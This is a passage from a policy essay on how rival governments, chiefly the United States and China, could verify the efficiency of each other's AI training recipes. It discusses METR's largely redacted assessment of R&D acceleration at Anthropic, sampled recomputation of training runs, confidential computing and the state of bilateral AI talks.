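METR had been examining Anthropic's internal records since August for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's list of what it received, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes pretraining metrics, training compute in each domain, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

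Evaluators with this kind of access have a model's score and its training compute, the two inputs to the regression by Mertens and colleagues. They could use these to estimate the efficiency of a secret recipe without reading any code.

METR's published conclusion is about the pace of progress, not the current level of efficiency. Most of the team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate 1.3 or three times the earlier one would not have surprised them. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, which leaves better training recipes as the most likely explanation.

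A rough calculation shows what this could mean for efficiency. Suppose that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, and that before the acceleration compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, as they did across the field. Effective compute then grew 12-fold a year. If capability now improves s times as fast and compute still grows fourfold:

Annual growth in efficiency = 12^s ÷ 4

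Efficiency would have to grow about sixfold a year if progress were 1.3 times as fast as before, 36-fold if it were twice as fast, and more than 400-fold if it were three times as fast. Anthropic's own growth rates may be quite different, and a capability index may not follow effective compute this neatly. But moderate uncertainty about the pace of progress still leads to very large uncertainty about efficiency.

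Readers can't check METR's judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details that might help its competitors progress faster. METR was allowed to say where its findings depended on redacted evidence. METR also notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained uncertain even with complete access.

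A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for METR's full report on the company's AI research and development. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. If Anthropic won't show this evidence to legislators in an allied country, it is unlikely to show it to Chinese inspectors.

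Evaluators also need a precise claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. Evaluators can't cleanly check efficiency claims either unless the parties first agree on a task, a scale and a reference recipe.

### Publishing the recipe

Under Plan A, declared developers in the United States and China would publish their training code and algorithms. Researchers in either country could then run the other's code on their own chips and measure its efficiency, which makes this the most revealing of the proposals.

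Publishing training methods would also make chip counts more useful. If both countries trained with the same published Methods, the ratio of their effective compute would be close to the ratio of the chips they used for training. Neither government would have to wonder whether the other's declared laboratories were five times as efficient as its own.

But a hidden project could use the published methods too. Suppose it has one two-hundredth of the declared developers' compute and a recipe one-fifth as efficient. It is behind by a factor of 1,000, and publication reduces this to 200. That is tolerable under Plan A because declared projects should have far more chips than hidden ones. Declared projects would have a smaller lead under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, because it caps their training runs at a level that a modest hidden cluster could reach. That agreement restricts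 efficiency research and has developers submit their code to a joint agency instead of publishing it.

If a developer published its training code, other researchers could run it and confirm that it produces a model as good as the declared one, but they couldn't rule out that the developer had withheld a better technique.

### Recomputing samples of a training run

A developer could instead declare a training run and let verifiers recompute parts of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines this method, among others, in a proposal for six largely independent layers of verification. Three layers are technical, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

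In outline, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals during training. It gives the verifiers a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy, the code and the data. A fingerprint is a short string that reveals nothing about a file but changes if the file changes, so the developer can't rewrite the record later. After the run, the verifiers choose some intervals at random. A separate cluster that both sides trust loads the copy from the start of each chosen interval, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the next saved copy. If they match, the developer probably trained the model as it declared.

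If a share f of the intervals is false and the verifiers recompute n of them, their chance of finding at least one false interval is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a developer has falsified a tenth of a training run's intervals, recomputing a random sample of 22 gives verifiers a 90 percent chance of catching at least one false interval. If DeepSeek had divided V3's pretraining into 1,000 intervals, recomputing 22 of them would have taken about 59,000 chip-hours, or roughly ten days on 256 chips. Verifiers would have to recompute more than 200 intervals, using over a fifth of the original run's chip-hours, to have the same chance of catching a developer that had falsified only one percent.

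The verifiers also have to rule out other runs on the same chips. They could use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing the site did, then check that the declared runs add up to the total. If a site with 100,000 H100s left 5 percent of its computing unexplained, it could perform about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP in secret each year, 63 times the limit in the MIRI draft. To rule out a single run of 10^24 FLOP, the verifiers would have to explain 99.92 percent of the year's computing. If a secret recipe were ten times as efficient, it could train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, and they would have to explain 99.992 percent to rule that out.

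Recomputing samples confirms how much compute went into a model but doesn't by itself show how efficient the recipe was. Baker and colleagues also want verifiers to be able to confirm a model's test results. One can infer from their design that verifiers could combine a confirmed score with a confirmed number of FLOP to get a reliable estimate of the declared recipe's efficiency, without the code having to leave the trusted cluster.

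The method isn't ready for use between rivals. Researchers still need ways to detect code and data that a developer has designed to cheat the check, and someone has to build suitable sensors and trusted clusters. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade all three technical layers until there is substantial progress on such problems.

### Confirming a claim without revealing the code

Confidential computing uses security features inside the chip to encrypt code and data so that outsiders can't read them, take a fingerprint of the program being run, and sign a statement with a secret key built into the hardware. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes such hardware as a step beyond data-centre logs, because it could reveal how a country had used its chips while keeping the training process secret.

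A chip could confirm, for instance, that a training run used less than 10^24 FLOP and only approved code. A rival would then know that the run was legal but not how good the resulting model was. To learn about efficiency, the parties would have to agree to an additional check, such as having the chip confirm the model's test score.

Basic versions of these features are already common because companies use them for cybersecurity. The harder problem is that each government would have to trust chips from suppliers it considers hostile. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning a chip's physical layout to check that it matches the published design, but this needs more research. For chips that lack the right features, they suggest network taps, devices that intercept the data chips exchange and compare it with the declared workload. Both sides could vet the taps in advance. Some versions would work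 with existing chips, but the strongest need redesigned hardware around the chips.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) proposes a system with two parts. Each country would install simple verification hardware in its own data centres, and the two would build a shared data centre whose hardware and code they had verified together. Sensitive records could go into this shared facility, which could be on neutral ground, and only the answers the parties had agreed on would come out. The system is meant to work even if algorithms improve quickly and developers can spread training over many small sites.

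Harack and colleagues judge that countries can't yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, discussed verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They wrote that the mechanisms vary in maturity and still need research and testing. Leading figures from the major AI developers had asked the US government in July to support work on such tools, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

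| Method | What a rival government could learn | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Efficiency, if the company lets them report it | In use at Anthropic |
| Published training code | Efficiency and the recipe itself | Possible now |
| Recomputed samples and sensors | Compute use, plus efficiency if verifiers also test the model | Unsolved technical problems |
| Network taps | Compute use and whether the workload matches the declaration | Devices and analysis still in development |
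| Confidential computing | Only the answers to agreed questions | Basic versions common, but not ones that rivals would trust |

### The cost of showing a recipe to a rival

In the example from the beginning, country B's recipe is five times as efficient as country A's, so a prohibited training run would take A two years and B just under five months. If A's inspectors read B's code, A learns how little warning it would have. But A can then use the same code, which cuts its own breakout time to just under five months. Country B loses about 19 months of warning by allowing the inspection, so it has a strong reason to refuse. Even if A's declared laboratories promised not to use the code, a covert project could still use it.

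Better verification technology doesn't remove this problem. Harack and colleagues judge that agreements to share knowledge can work today if the sender considers the risk of misuse tolerable, and they give the same rating for after five years of effort. The sender can't easily check what the other side does with the knowledge.

Neutral inspectors could examine the recipe and report only their conclusions, much as METR does for the public at Anthropic. But both governments would have to trust the inspectors, who would still remember what they had seen. A valuable technique may be simple enough to describe in a few sentences. Scher suggests an AI reviewer instead. Deleting it afterwards would solve the memory problem, but the parties would first have to agree that it was honest.

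A country could also disclose a measured efficiency figure while keeping the recipe secret. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes annual reports from AI companies that would contain a similar figure. An efficiency figure would give a rival little to copy, although a very high one would show that a major improvement exists and is worth looking for.

A figure published without evidence is easy to distort. Anthropic said publicly in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. The public statement was consistent with the evidence but made the effect seem smaller. A country under a treaty would have a stronger motive to understate its efficiency.

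Two governments could also measure efficiency with small reference runs. This is an inference from the trusted data centres that Harack's and Baker's teams describe. The governments would agree on a reference recipe and a test. Each would load its own recipe into a sealed cluster and train models of several sizes. The cluster would report only how much less compute each recipe needed than the reference to reach the same scores, then erase everything else. With 1,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation, a run of 10^22 FLOP would take about seven hours and one of 10^23 FLOP about three days.

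Small runs could badly underestimate a recipe that works best at scale. If the recipe's advantage doubled with every tenfold increase in compute, roughly as the early Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, a fivefold advantage at 10^22 FLOP would become 80-fold at 10^26. Runs at several sizes would help inspectors detect such a trend, but they would still have to extrapolate a long way.

A country could also submit an old recipe for testing and keep its best one secret. Verifiers could discourage this by checking that the tested code has the same fingerprint as the code used in the country's large declared runs. The country would then have to avoid using its secret recipe in its declared laboratories. If that recipe were five times as efficient as the one it submitted, those laboratories would get only a fifth of the effective compute they could have had from the same chips. A company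 in a competitive market would be unlikely to accept that, but a government preparing a breakout might.

### What declared laboratories can't reveal

All of these methods apply to laboratories that a country has declared. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task. A government that had measured the training recipe at every declared laboratory would still have to guess which recipe a covert project was using.

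Measuring the efficiency of a rival's declared recipe would mainly reduce the longest estimate of breakout time. Suppose a hidden recipe could be anywhere from as efficient as the best public one to ten times as efficient, and a prohibited run would take two years with the public recipe. Breakout would then take between 73 days and two years. If inspectors find that the declared recipe is three times as efficient as the public one, the longest breakout time falls to eight months, because a covert project could at least use that recipe. The shortest remains 73 days, so the government still has to prepare for the same worst case.

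Inspections of declared laboratories could still make it less likely that a country is hiding a much better training recipe, because the country would have to run any large experiments with that recipe on its hidden chips.

### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have not announced any agreement to verify each other's AI development. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces their current dialogue to the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing. China presented the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while the United States at first issued no matching statement. The essay lists access and verification among the concerns that could undermine the talks.

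During Xi's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed this in the November essay. Axios reported at the time that the two countries had also agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence. A hotline could help in an emergency, but each government would decide what to report.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) reported that no written statement released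 after the talks included that agreement. None of these commitments gives either government a right to inspect the other's chips, let alone its training code.
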